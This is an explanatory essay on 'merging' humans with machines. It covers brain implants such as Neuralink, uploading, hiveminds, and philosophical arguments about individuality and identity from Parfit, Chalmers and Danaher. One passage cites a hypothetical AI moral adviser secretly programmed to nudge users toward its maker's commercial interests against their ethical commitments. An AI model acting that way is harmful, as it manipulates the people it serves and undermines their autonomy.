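# Would merging with machines cost people their autonomy and fix their values? The arguments and the replies

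## What would merging with machines involve, and why do some people want it?

Merging with machines, which people in Silicon Valley often call "the merge", is the lasting integration of a human mind with computing systems or, through those systems, with other minds. The term covers cases as different as a person leaving much of their thinking to a chatbot and a group of people's minds fusing into one. Some technologists expect and want a merger. Critics object that it would take away people's individuality and autonomy, make their values more alike, and fix those values permanently.

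The futurist Ray Kurzweil spread the idea through books such as *The Singularity Is Near*. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) summarises his "singularity" thesis as the claim that technology will soon let humans transcend the limits of their biological brains. Kurzweil reaffirmed the aim of merging with machines at an event in September 2026, where he described the smartphone as a barrier that slows people's access to AI and said, "Ultimately, we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain."

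In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, argued that the merge is gradual and had already begun, because people do what their phones prompt them to do and social media feeds determine how they feel. He admitted that he had "a very hard time resisting what the algorithms want me to do". He still called a merge "probably our best-case scenario", because he expected humans and a superhuman AI to fight if they remained separate species that both wanted to dominate.

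Altman said a merge could mean electrodes in the brain or just a very close friendship with a chatbot. Because the word covers such different things, an objection that is serious for one kind of merger can be irrelevant to another, so it helps to consider the main forms separately, from the shallowest to the deepest.

### Five forms of merger

**Reliance on an AI assistant.** Only a screen, a keyboard or a voice links the person to the computer. This reliance is a candidate for merger because the person habitually hands over steps of reasoning they used to carry out themselves. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) includes phone assistants, diagnostic systems for doctors and automated financial planners among such "AI advisors". It also describes a common distinction between tools and enhancements, under which a calculator is a tool because it gives the right product without making its user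 any better at multiplication. By that standard, most AI assistants are tools too.

The philosopher Émile Torres thinks heavy use of a tool amounts to merger, though this is open to dispute. In *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) argues that students who offload their critical thinking are building AI into their cognitive systems, and might experience its sudden loss as "a serious if reversible form of brain damage". Torres puts ChatGPT's users at 900 million a week and cites a survey in which 72% of American teenagers used AI for companionship. These figures measure use rather than dependence, and many of those users could presumably stop without much trouble. Erler and Müller describe a deeper version, still only a proposal, in which a moral adviser would monitor a person's body, mental states and surroundings, warn of bias, and work out what the person's stated values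 imply.

A **brain–computer interface** is a device that reads from or stimulates the brain and exchanges signals with a computer. Some use surgically implanted electrodes. Others record from outside the head, for instance by electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical activity at the scalp. Implants give a sharper signal but carry risks of bleeding, infection and brain damage.

Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, is the most prominent maker of brain implants. The first person to receive its implant was Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down in an accident. In January 2024 a surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, a region that controls movement. Software now turns the brain activity that accompanies an intended movement into a command, so Arbaugh can move a cursor by thinking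 about where it should go. The implant sends signals about movement from his brain to a computer, but it puts no AI-generated thoughts into his head. Vance therefore overstates the connection in *The Merge*, a magazine profile with the same title as Altman's post, when he describes AI "fused right into his brain".

On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to launch a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. The trial, called LINK, is for people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control voluntary movement. More than 30 people had taken part in the company's work by then, according to Silverman in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. The implant is still investigational, so Neuralink cannot yet market it.

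China is closer to having an ordinary market for implants. Its regulator registered NEO, an implant from Neuracle Technology, in March 2026. Liu (2026) reported in *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* that a man in Shanghai with an impaired hand received the first commercial NEO implant on 13 July. NEO decodes signals from just outside the brain's protective membrane and uses them to drive an external device that helps the hand move.

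NEO and Neuralink's current implant read signals from the brain, while Blindsight, Neuralink's second product, would send signals into it. Blindsight would use images from a camera to stimulate the visual cortex so that a blind person saw spots of light. Musk said on 3 December that the first human implantation was close (zhangguanghua, 2026, *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*).

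Several rivals hope to do without electrodes in the brain, and they are at an earlier stage:

- Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded in a personal capacity, came out of stealth in January 2026 with a seed round that SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) put at about $252 million. It plans to connect with neurons through molecules, as Bowden (2026), in *Sam Altman's Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI*, explains.
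- Subsense, which Kurzweil now advises, wants people to inhale nanoparticles that a cap with magnetic coils would then control. Oreskovic reports that the company is experimenting on mice and that the cap it displayed was a mock-up.
- Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million in October 2026 to read the brain with ultrasound, according to Constantin (2026), in *'The pieces are finally in place'*.
- Conduit is training models to turn thoughts into text from recordings made outside the skull. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, predicts that within a couple of years people will mainly talk to their AIs by thinking.

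All of this is still far from a machine that shares in a person's thinking. Aleph, another ultrasound company, estimates in *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain. Aleph has a competing product to promote, but its estimate is if anything generous to electrodes, since 0.001% of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons is 860,000, or 860 for every electrode. Musk has spoken of interfaces that would eventually yield "superhuman intelligence", but Erler and Müller remark that how this would happen is much less clear than the ambition.

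**Gradual replacement of brain functions.** In gradual replacement, a machine takes over the work of brain tissue, whereas an interface passes messages to and from it. Medicine already uses more limited devices of this kind. Cochlear implants restore hearing, and in October 2026 China approved an auditory brainstem implant, which bypasses the ear and the auditory nerve, according to People's Daily Online's *中国初の埋め込み型聴覚神経インターフェース製品が正式承認* (2026). These devices supply input in place of a damaged sense and leave reasoning and choosing to the brain.

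The full version of merging is a thought experiment, which the philosopher David Chalmers describes in *Mind Uploading* (2014). A tiny robot attaches itself to one neuron, learns to simulate its behavior and connections, and then takes its place, perhaps sending the processing to an outside computer by radio. The robot then does the same to the next neuron, and so on. If each substitute behaves exactly as the original did, the person goes on acting as before and may not notice any change. Someone could also stop halfway, with a brain that is part tissue and part machine.

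**Uploading** a person means running their mind as software. Gradual replacement ends in an upload once the last neuron has been replaced. The other route is scanning, and Chalmers reports a widespread view that a destructive scan may come first. Technicians would freeze a brain, analyse it layer by layer, record the neurons and their connections, and load the result into a computer model that simulates how neurons behave. A scan that left the brain intact would need far finer imaging than any Chalmers saw on the horizon in 2014. By either route, the computer replaces the brain instead of connecting to it. Nobody has uploaded a human being. Altman has called uploading the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge and said that he would love it, and Torres reports that Altman has signed up with a company, Nectome, to have it done after his death.

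**Minds linked through machines.** Brain interfaces in two people, connected by a computer, could in principle carry a thought from one brain to the other. Uploads might share thoughts more easily, since they could copy memories to one another as files. The extreme result would be a hivemind, a larger agent formed by several minds. This too is hypothetical, although Erler and Müller cite reports that the American and Chinese militaries are considering brain-to-brain messages to let soldiers communicate silently. Neuralink calls its cursor-control product "Telepathy" and Conduit uses the word for thought-to-text, but both connect one person to a machine.

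The more deeply a technology merges people with machines, the fewer people use it. Hundreds of millions of people rely on AI assistants to some degree, Neuralink has a few dozen participants, and nobody has merged in the ways that trouble critics most.

### Why people want it

People who have implants today want them for medical reasons, to be able to type, play games or use a hand again. Advocates of merger hope for more than restoring lost functions, and their reasons fall into roughly four groups.

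The most common reason for wanting to merge with machines is to gain ability. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives the start-up's mission as joining biological and artificial intelligence "to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". Kurzweil says the whole point of humans is to "expand who we are". OpenAI's list includes "agency", whose loss is one of critics' main fears. Advocates expect that a faster and more direct link to a machine would help people get more of what they want.

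Longer life is the main attraction of uploading. Software does not age, and an upload could move to new hardware when the old wore out.

Some people also hope that merging would bring them closer to others. A link between minds might let one person share an experience that they could never put into words. Altman wrote of wanting "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else", with both people and AIs as members.

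Finally, some people want to merge with machines to keep pace with AI. They think people who don't enhance themselves will lose their jobs, or control of the future, to machines. The philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes this reasoning in *The Future of the Mind*, does not think AI companies should decide what form the mind takes. Unlike the other motives, this one gives people a reason to merge even if they see nothing attractive in merging.

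### Four claims against it

Opponents often make several complaints without distinguishing them. Torres, for example, moves within a few paragraphs from who will own the computers to whether uploaded people would still be separate from one another. Four claims need to be considered separately.

One claim is that merging with machines would end individuality, so that a person would no longer be a distinct subject with their own point of view, character and projects. Torres imagines uploaded minds trading memories and personality traits until the boundaries between them become porous and everyone melds into "a giant amorphous digital hive mind".

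Another objection is that merging with machines undermines autonomy, which means governing one's life by values and reasons that are one's own. Erler and Müller describe an AI adviser whose maker has secretly programmed it to nudge users towards choices that suit the maker's business, even when these conflict with the users' ethical commitments.

Another claim is that merger makes people's values alike. This is called homogenisation, a fall in the variety of values, beliefs or ways of thinking across a population. If a hundred million people took moral advice from the same system, their opinions might drift towards its answers even though each person had consulted it freely.

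The last claim is that merger causes value lock-in, in which the values that guide the powerful become so entrenched that they are very unlikely to change much again. This could happen, for example, under a government of uploads who never age and who have edited themselves so that they can never doubt their present convictions.

Any of these could be true while the others were false. A user steered by a dishonest adviser is still one distinct person. People whose values have grown alike might still change their minds together every few decades. If each person froze their own convictions, a population's convictions could be fixed for good and still vary widely.

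Whether the original person survives is a separate question. Schneider imagines someone who adds a memory chip, then a chip that connects their mind to the internet, then more, and asks, "At what point will you even be you?" Chalmers imagines a scanner that copies the brain of a man called Dave without damaging it. There are now two conscious beings, one biological and one digital, and it seems natural to say that the biological one is Dave. But if the digital one is only a copy in that case, it is hard to see why destroying the biological one would turn the copy into Dave. Chalmers leans towards the view that a person could survive uploading that destroys the brain, but says he would hesitate before trying it.

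Solving that puzzle would do little to settle the four claims. If Dave survived his upload, he might still spend centuries under the control of the company that owns the server. If he died in the scanner, the new person who woke up in the computer might be as independent and as changeable as anyone alive today.

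## In what sense could merging end a person's individuality?

A merger could take away part of a person's individuality and leave the rest. Two people might want different things from life even if they felt all the same sensations, and agreeing about everything would not make them feel each other's pain. How much individuality a person would lose therefore depends on what the machine connects, and how tightly.

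### How two minds could become one

The corpus callosum, a thick bundle of some 200–250 million nerve fibres, connects the two halves of the human brain. Surgeons sometimes cut it to treat severe epilepsy, and each half then seems to have its own knowledge, preferences and attention. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) proposes the reverse operation. If cutting the fibres turns one mind into two, then enough artificial connections between two brains should merge their minds into one, with a single conscious process that could draw on the knowledge of both. Removing the connections might bring back two minds, neither with access to what the other knew.

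They guessed that such a link would need a number of connections of the same order as the corpus callosum, "probably at least millions". The devices they could point to in 2012 had far fewer. A person had moved a robotic hand by thought using an array of 96 electrodes, and cochlear implants had about 20. They regarded the rest as a matter of scaling up, but going from 96 electrodes to the corpus callosum's 200 million fibres would be a roughly two-million-fold increase. Even an implant with 1,000 electrodes would have only one for every 200,000 fibres.

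The true requirement may be much lower. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* describes a patient, BT, whose surgeon cut almost all of the corpus callosum but spared a small part at the back. On tasks that normally expose a split between the hemispheres, BT did about as well as people with an intact corpus callosum. A small share of the usual fibres can apparently keep two hemispheres working together. But BT's hemispheres had worked together before the operation, whereas two strangers' brains would have no such history.

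Sotala and Valpola accept that a link between two brains would not work at once. In their account of attention, rival interpretations of incoming signals compete within each area of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and input from other areas helps decide which one wins. Because the areas all influence one another, they tend to settle on the same object at the same time. Two linked brains would also settle on a common object once each could influence the competition in the other. But each area would first have to learn from experience what the foreign signals meant, which Sotala and Valpola expect to take at least days, and more likely months or years.

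They also doubt that wiring two brains directly to each other is the best method. Living brain tissue apparently cannot support two streams of conscious attention, because their patterns of activity would interfere with each other, so a direct link would probably leave the pair with one stream. They prefer an exocortex, a prosthetic extension of the cortex that would grow together with its owner's brain and could then connect to other people's. An exocortex might keep several streams of attention separate while storing everyone's memories in common. An economist who shared memories with a physicist could notice a connection between their fields that neither would have known to ask about.

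These designs would affect individuality very differently. A pair with one stream of attention no longer has two points of view. A pair with one memory and two streams of attention might still be two subjects, although they would share a past and could hide nothing from each other. Sotala and Valpola also describe a milder arrangement in which one mind receives another's memories but goes on thinking in its own way. That person would gain a great deal of knowledge and apparently lose no individuality.

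Existing technology is far from any of these. *Merging Minds* (Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, 2023) describes BrainNet, which researchers presented in 2019. Two "senders" watched a game like Tetris and decided whether to rotate a falling block. Software read each decision from the electrical activity at their scalps and sent it over the internet to a third player, who could not see the screen and received the decision through magnetic stimulation of the visual part of the brain. The third player then decided what to do, and the senders could send a correction. *Merging Minds* distinguishes weak links, through which separate people collaborate, from strong links, which create a new joint entity. BrainNet is clearly a weak link, since each message was a yes or a no and the third player could ignore it.

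### What split brains and conjoined twins can tell us

The reverse operation is only as plausible as the claim that the original operation makes two minds. Zohny and Savulescu (2024) describe, in *When Two Become One*, the kind of experiment that provides evidence for that claim. An experimenter flashes a word on the left side of the patient's field of view, so that it reaches only the right hemisphere. The patient, whose left hemisphere controls speech, reports seeing nothing. Yet the patient's left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, picks out the object the word names. Asked to explain the choice, the patient may make up a reason. When researchers questioned one boy's hemispheres separately about his future, the right hemisphere's answer was that he wanted to be a racing driver, and the left's was that he wanted to be a draftsman.

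Philosophers and neuroscientists still dispute what this means. *Hemispheric disparity theory* presents the puzzle as three statements that cannot all be true: each person has one mind, produced by one integrated brain; the operation produces two separate conscious experiences; and patients report a largely unified experience. The neuroscientist Roger Sperry accepted the second statement and rejected the third. Others deny that there are ever two experiences. *Hemispheric disparity theory* rejects the first statement, arguing that the unity of the mind is only apparent and doesn't depend on the corpus callosum.

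Sotala and Valpola's argument depends on something close to Sperry's view. If a split-brain patient remains one conscious subject whose hemispheres have trouble exchanging information, then joining two brains might only improve the flow of information between two subjects. Zohny and Savulescu also note that people born without a corpus callosum have relatively few problems, which suggests that the hemispheres can learn to share information in other ways.

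Conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan offer a comparison with merging because they are two people whose brains have been joined from the start. A natural bridge connects their brains at the thalamus, a relay station deep inside. Each can report what the other's eyes see and point to where someone has touched the other's body. When Tatiana eats certain foods that Krista dislikes, Krista feels that dislike. The philosopher Sebo writes in *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds* that, by the twins' own account, one of them can control three of their arms and legs, and they can switch between joint and separate control of these limbs.

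They also say they can talk to each other inside their heads, although Zohny and Savulescu know of no one who has tested this.

Nobody can tell by experiment whether the twins share one experience or have two very similar ones. Some philosophers argue that they do share experiences, based on how local areas of the brain process information. Sebo, who works on the question with the philosopher Luke Roelofs, treats them as "networked" minds, meaning separate minds that pass mental states to each other directly. Either way, they are still two girls with different tastes, so a permanent link that carries sights, touch and movement evidently doesn't have to end the individuality of the people it connects. Their case is weaker evidence about adults who link up later, because the twins' brains grew together and had a lifetime to adapt.

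### Two kinds of unity, and many degrees

The twins share much of their experience but remain two agents, while a close-knit team acts as one agent without sharing experience. *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, by the philosophers Danaher and Petersen, who think a hivemind could be worth wanting, therefore measures mergers along two axes. Rational unity is the degree to which several minds share beliefs, desires, intentions and deliberation, so that they act as one agent. Phenomenal unity is the degree to which they have the same conscious experience. Both depend on how much the members share and for how long. The table roughly places some real and imagined cases on the two axes.

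| Case | Rational unity | Phenomenal unity |
|---|---|---|
| A typical state | Weak, given how much its citizens disagree | None that anyone can detect |
| A close couple | Often high, with occasional conflicts | None |
| A grandmother who watches through a parent's eyes as a baby takes its first steps (imagined) | Low | Partial and brief |
| Krista and Tatiana Hogan | Partial, since they can act jointly or separately | Partial, if they really share experiences |
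| The Borg, the hivemind in *Star Trek* (fictional) | Almost complete | Almost complete |

Merging along different axes would threaten different parts of individuality. An employee who adopted all of a company's goals would have no projects of their own, but would still be the only one to feel their toothache. Two people with high phenomenal unity and little rational unity might both feel the same toothache but disagree about whether to see a dentist.

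Danaher and Petersen also use "hivemind" in two senses. In the broad sense, individuals form a larger agent but remain individuals, as the members of a couple or a company do. In the narrow sense, they dissolve into the larger agent, and nobody could pick them out as separate agents. Danaher and Petersen see no sharp line between the two. That seems right, but the extremes still differ, and only the narrow hivemind ends individuality outright.

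Zohny and Savulescu illustrate the range with three couples. "Connected companions" are an ordinary modern couple who text and call but share no thoughts or emotions directly. A "harmonized pair" use brain-to-brain interfaces to exchange some thoughts and occasionally emotions, while each keeps a separate identity and consciousness. A "singular duo" have become one psychology, with memories, preferences and habits of thought from both.

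The case of Sarah, an imaginary therapy patient, falls between those of the companions and the harmonized pair. She and her partner wear bands of electrodes, and software recognises the brain activity that goes with thoughts such as "yes" or "I love you" and speaks the message into the other's ear. Implants under the skin turn emotions into warmth or vibration, so she feels her palm grow warm when he imagines holding her hand. Zohny and Savulescu think the couple could do all this with existing technology and would be hardly more merged than any other couple.

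To judge how far a merger has gone, they would ask:

- how quickly it happened;
- how long it lasts and how stable it is;
- how much voluntary control each person keeps;
- how far each depends on the other's brain, for example to recall a memory;
- whether the two think of themselves as one merged mind.

Control and dependence seem the most telling of these. Sarah can take off the band and still remember her own life and make her own plans. Someone who needed a partner's brain to do either would have lost much more, even if they still felt separate. How people describe themselves is weaker evidence, since devoted couples already say they are one. Even a singular duo might describe itself wrongly. Zohny and Savulescu point out that a second consciousness could persist in the merged mind without being able to report its existence.

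Speed also matters, because a sudden merger could break most of the direct links of memory, intention and character between a person and whoever wakes up afterwards. Zohny and Savulescu liken this to a death. A slow merger might preserve those links from each stage to the next. But even if two people take thirty years to become a singular duo, the result is still one mind instead of two.

### What two people lose when they fuse

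The philosopher Derek Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, imagined two people whose bodies grow into one while they are unconscious. One person wakes up and can remember living both lives. No memories need disappear, but, Parfit wrote, "some things must be lost", because the two had different characters, desires and intentions.

Some of the two people's traits fit together. If one likes the architect Palladio and plans to visit Venice, and the other likes the painter Giotto and plans to visit Padua, the new person can have both tastes and make both trips, since the cities are close. Other traits conflict. Parfit supposed that he hated red hair and always voted Labour, and that the other person loved red hair and always voted Conservative. He suggested that opposed desires of equal strength cancel out, and that where one is stronger, it survives in a weaker form. The new person would therefore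 be indifferent to red hair and would not consistently vote for either party.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, returned to the case with differences that matter more. He imagines that he loves Wagner's music and always votes Socialist, and that he fuses with a Conservative who hates Wagner. The result is "a tone-deaf floating voter". This person remembers being both moved and bored by the operas, and remembers voting for each party out of conviction, but no longer has either conviction. Under Parfit's rule, if the Socialist's beliefs had been stronger, the new person would still lean towards socialism, but less firmly than the Socialist did.

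Parfit did not conclude that fusion is death. In the 1971 paper he observed that many people welcome treatments that change their character, and that people could choose a partner for fusion as carefully as they choose a husband or wife, perhaps after a "trial fusion". In the book he said the value of fusion depends on how much of the original person carries over and whether that person would value the resulting person's traits. If the struggle for socialism and the music of Wagner were all that gave his life meaning, fusing with the Conservative might be "nearly as bad as death". But a fusion that removed only traits he disliked and added ones he admired might be better than carrying on as he was.

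The rule of cancellation is an assumption, and real minds might not follow it. Someone who inherited both a love and a hatred of Wagner could end up torn instead of indifferent. Sotala and Valpola note that ordinary people already have many contradictory preferences, and they expect that merging could also produce new, unpredicted ones. In one of their examples, two minds merge to promote communism, then find on further study that one favours Leninism and the other Maoism. They may then want to separate. The philosopher Grant Gillett objected that fusion was hard even to imagine. In *A Response* (1987), Parfit himself agreed that the case "raises many doubts" and said this was why he had given it "little more than a glance".

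Part of the case doesn't depend on the rule. Nobody can be both a wholehearted Socialist and a wholehearted Conservative, so if two such people become a single agent, at least one must lose a commitment that helped make them who they were. The more alike two people already were, the less of their character and projects they would lose, though they would still lose their separate points of view.

### Would uploaded minds all meld together?

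The digital hivemind that Torres predicts for uploaded people would be a hivemind in the narrow sense. The prediction doesn't follow from the ease of trading memories, because people who can share their memories won't necessarily share all of them. Anyone with an internet connection can publish their diary today, but few people do. Sotala and Valpola list several reasons for uploads to hold back. They might be ashamed of some thoughts or be keeping friends' secrets. They might also fear a trap, since an enemy could build a flawed mind to infect any group that let it in.

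Sharing every memory would not necessarily produce a single mind. Parfit's Socialist and Conservative could exchange complete memories without fusing, and each might then understand the other perfectly but still vote as before. Sotala and Valpola imagine a far-off society in which merged minds have traded or stolen nearly everything they can know, and differ only in their basic preferences and goals. They suggest that speaking of individuals there might no longer be meaningful. But a society of minds with rival goals is not the single hivemind Torres describes. How far sharing memories could erode individuality depends on whether a memory can pass from one mind to another without its owner's desires, and nobody knows whether it can.

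Sotala and Valpola's argument about selection gives Torres's prediction some support. An upload could earn money and spend it on computing power to run copies of itself, or sell employers the right to copy it. Copies of a worker who was a tenth of a per cent better than the next best might then fill an entire profession. If minds that didn't care about preserving their identity could merge freely, and merging made them more productive, they could eventually outnumber everyone else. The boundaries between people would weaken over time even if most of the original uploads had wanted to keep them.

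This argument holds only if merging is advantageous, the law lets people copy and merge minds freely, and those who refuse can't protect themselves. It also doesn't show that all minds would merge into one. Sotala and Valpola compare merged minds to bacteria, which take up useful genes from one another with no regard for a "genetic identity". But bacteria have exchanged genes throughout their history and are still separate, competing cells. Universal melding is one possible future for uploads, but Torres gives no reason to think it is the likely one.

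### Losing individuality and ceasing to exist

Susan Schneider makes a different objection, which would apply even to someone who uploaded without ever sharing thoughts with anyone. In a passage from her book *Artificial You* (2019) printed in the magazine Nautilus, she warns that people who enhance themselves radically may end their lives without knowing it. She argues against patternism, the view that a person survives wherever the pattern of their mind survives. In her example, from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, a dying man gets up from the scanner still in his old body, while an android sets off to live his life. The man and the android both have the pattern, as Dave and his digital copy do, but they can't both be the same person, so the pattern alone is not enough for survival.

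Chalmers replies with a slower procedure. Suppose that surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job, and that after 100 months no biological brain remains. It is hard to believe that any one month's work turns Dave into somebody else. If it did, we could ask the same question about smaller and smaller replacements, until the loss of a single neuron could kill a person. If Dave survives each step, he survives the whole procedure. Chalmers adds that Dave could stay conscious throughout, and he regards an unbroken stream of consciousness as a very strong reason to say that the same person remains.

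An opponent can answer that survival comes in degrees and that Dave dies a little each month. Chalmers responds that the matter in everyone's brain is replaced over the years, so by that standard ordinary life would also kill people gradually. The argument also assumes that the circuits can support consciousness, which Chalmers thinks likely and Schneider leaves open. Chalmers is "reasonably confident" that a person could survive gradual uploading. He is less sure about replacing the whole brain at once, because survival may depend on the intermediate stages. Philosophers are divided on such cases. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 of them about teletransportation, in which a machine destroys the body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Of those surveyed, 38% leaned towards saying that the person would survive and 31% leaned towards calling it death.

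Chalmers's reply does not show that individuality would survive a merger between people. Dave's circuits do what his neurons did, so his character and projects stay as they were, whereas a link to another person's brain is meant to change how both people think. His argument also fails when there are two people at the start. Suppose that Albert and Bob merge slowly into a person whom Sotala and Valpola call "Albob". If small steps preserve identity, then Albert is Albob and Bob is Albob, so Albert is Bob, which is false because they were two different people. Parfit held that the person who results from a fusion is neither of the original two, but that they could still reasonably regard the fusion as better than death.

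## Is separate individuality worth protecting?

Parfit thought that two people could reasonably prefer fusion to death, but most people would say that someone with a good life ahead shouldn't want to fuse. The Borg in *Star Trek* are frightening largely because they turn individuals into parts of a collective. Danaher and Petersen imagine a collective that arrives tomorrow and lets each person choose freely whether to join. They argue that joining could be good, even in the extreme case where members stop being separate individuals.

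They claim only that a hivemind is one of several futures worth wanting, not that it is the best. In his blog post *In Defence of the Hivemind Society (New Paper)* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2020), Danaher called the paper "a bit out of leftfield" and invited criticism and even ridicule.

### The argument from openness

Danaher and Petersen begin with an argument meant to loosen their readers' imaginations:

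1. If moral norms and preferences change dramatically over time and between cultures, people should be open to the possibility that their present ones are wrong, and willing to consider or experiment with others.
2. Moral norms and preferences do change in this way.
3. So people should be open to the possibility that their present norms are wrong, and willing to consider or experiment with others.

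They add that individualism, the view that individual people matter most morally, is one of the norms that Western societies currently favour. People in those societies should therefore be open to alternatives, including hiveminds.

To support the second premise, they point out that a white man in Europe in the late 1700s would probably have endorsed slavery, colonialism and legal torture, and thought that women should have fewer rights than men. Individualism also developed over several centuries in Europe, and some ancient Greek societies put the family and the state before the individual.

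The conclusion is easy to accept because it is so weak. It applies to every alternative to present morality, including ones that would protect individuals more than the law does now. In Danaher and Petersen's own examples, the people who abolished slavery and torture and gave women legal rights extended to more individuals a protection that only some had enjoyed. If past moral change is any guide to what should come next, these examples support individualism.

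Danaher and Petersen accept that an open mind still needs standards for judging what it considers. They also expect people to move towards hiveminds in small steps, each of which people could justify by values they already hold. Someone at a dull party might press an implanted button to tell their husband silently that they want to leave. Later devices might share sights, then touch, then feelings. But a good reason for an early step may not be a reason for the last one, because the person at the party wants to reach a husband who is a separate person and can act on the message.

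Openness to experiment also favours some mergers over others. A person who tries a brain link for a month and then removes it can say whether life was better with it. After a complete fusion, neither of the people who agreed to it is left to judge it. The new mind might be content, but it would be judging by preferences the fusion gave it. Parfit's tone-deaf floating voter, for example, presumably wouldn't miss the Wagner that one of the original people loved.

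Zohny and Savulescu imagine a better trial, in which a fully merged couple reverts to the two original minds for a few hours each week. The originals could then say what they thought of the arrangement, but the verdict might still be unclear. In the example, the merged mind wants to take antidepressants and one or both of the originals do not, and it isn't obvious whose wishes should count. Danaher and Petersen themselves advise people to try moderate forms of hivemind before doing anything irreversible.

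### Intimacy, achievement and meaning

Danaher and Petersen argue that a hivemind would be desirable because it would bring enough of four recognised goods (intimacy, achievement, impartiality and meaning) to make up for what people lost. Their argument allows for some loss. A devoted parent may give up some success at work, but people don't usually conclude from this that parenthood is undesirable.

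People want to be close to one another, but separate minds always leave some barrier between them. Danaher and Petersen quote Ernest Becker's description of people who "keep bumping up against each other with their exteriors". Minds that shared experiences directly could get past that barrier. One objection is that intimacy requires two separate people, so a complete merger would end it. Danaher and Petersen reply that members of a looser hivemind would keep some individuality, and that even a complete merger would only fully achieve the closeness people already seek when they try to find out what others are really like.

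Keeping some individuality preserves intimacy, but only by stopping short of complete fusion. The appeal to what people already seek is less convincing, because something can improve as two people grow closer and still disappear when they become one. A conversation, for example, gets better as the speakers understand each other better, but it needs more than one mind. Danaher had noticed a version of this problem two years earlier in the Philosophical Disquisitions post *Morality and the Separateness of Persons* (2018), where he observed that "there is no sharing" if only one thinker or experiencer remains.

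Friendship and love also seem to need a second person for other reasons. Part of the value of being loved is that the other person could have felt otherwise. A friend who disagrees with you is useful because they may have seen something you missed. Zohny and Savulescu think doctors should treat a fully merged couple as a single patient. If they are right, two people who fused to be closer to each other would become one person without a partner.

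The argument about achievement starts from how little people can do alone. Danaher and Petersen say that an untrained human in the wild would die sooner than a chimpanzee. Humans thrive because groups have built up tools and knowledge, and research now takes such large teams that sometimes nobody understands a whole scientific paper. Danaher and Petersen infer that people will need more rational unity to keep solving problems, perhaps enough to be called a "hivemind".

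But separate people wrote those papers, so their success is evidence for cooperation. Cooperation can also become much tighter without anyone merging. Lyreskog and colleagues describe an experiment in which three monkeys used their brain activity to move a marker to a target and earn a treat. The marker moved along three axes and each monkey controlled only two of them, so none could do the task alone. Together they managed it, although none knew that the others existed and they had no intimacy or intention to work together.

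Danaher and Petersen answer that the result often matters more than who achieved it. A cure for cancer would be worth having no matter who found it. That is true, but it favours fusion only if fused minds would find cures that separate minds could not. Danaher and Petersen concede that a "nagging suspicion" may remain that individualism is built into the idea of achievement as a good.

Danaher and Petersen argue that a hivemind's life could be meaningful. They draw on Baptiste Le Bihan, who defends the Buddhist view that there is no self against the charge that it makes life pointless. On some theories, a life is meaningful if it contains satisfaction. On others, it must bring about something valuable, such as truth or beauty, and on others it needs both. None of these theories requires the satisfaction or the achievement to belong to a single human being. Danaher and Petersen also cite the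 philosopher Robert Nozick, who thought that people gain meaning by transcending their limits, especially by joining a larger whole. They suggest that a hivemind would be such a whole, and that it might last far longer than a human life, as corporations outlive their founders.

Even if a hivemind could have a meaningful life, that gives nobody a reason to prefer it to the meaningful life they might have without joining. People already join larger wholes, such as families, religions and political movements, without dissolving into them. The comparison with corporations is also less encouraging than it sounds, because a corporation that outlives its founders doesn't keep them alive. Joining a hivemind lengthens a person's life only if they survive the process, and elsewhere in the paper Danaher and Petersen compare complete dissolution to voluntary euthanasia. They add that parts of the person,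 including some of their sentience, would continue inside the hivemind. That might console some people, but it isn't what people usually mean by a longer life.

### Impartiality, Parfit and the Buddhist view of the self

Danaher and Petersen also argue that individualism makes people worse by encouraging them to favour themselves and overrate their own virtue. They think a hivemind would achieve "a perfected form of impartial altruism" if it erased the distinctions between people.

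Lyreskog and colleagues discuss this argument briefly and remark that it isn't clear how a collective mind would produce a more impartial morality. The problem seems serious. Danaher and Petersen define a society so broadly that a hivemind could have as few as two members, and two selfish people who fused might simply become one selfish person, with no more concern for the neighbours than before. If everyone on Earth joined, there would be no other humans left to neglect or help, and the mind would merely be prudent in relieving its own pain.

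Parfit offers a more promising route to impartiality. He held that a person's identity over time consists in overlapping memories, intentions and other mental connections, with no deeper fact behind them. To illustrate what follows from this, Danaher suggests in his 2018 post that the person you will be in 20 years may have quite different values from yours, and may be more like a stranger down the street than you now believe. It is therefore fair to ask why you should care so much more about that future person than about the stranger. Parfit found this view liberating. He wrote "I now live in the open air" after adopting it, whereas before he had felt shut inside a glass tunnel.

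Parfit used this view against a principle that philosophers call the separateness of persons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, many people think it is acceptable to seek the greatest total benefit within one life but wrong to do so across several lives, because some people would bear the burdens while others got the benefits. On this view, someone may sensibly have a painful operation now to avoid worse pain later, but the same reasoning does not justify making one person suffer to spare another. Parfit thought this difference mattered less if identity was not a deep fact. *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* (Steuwer 2020) argues that he was mistaken to draw this moral conclusion from his account of identity.

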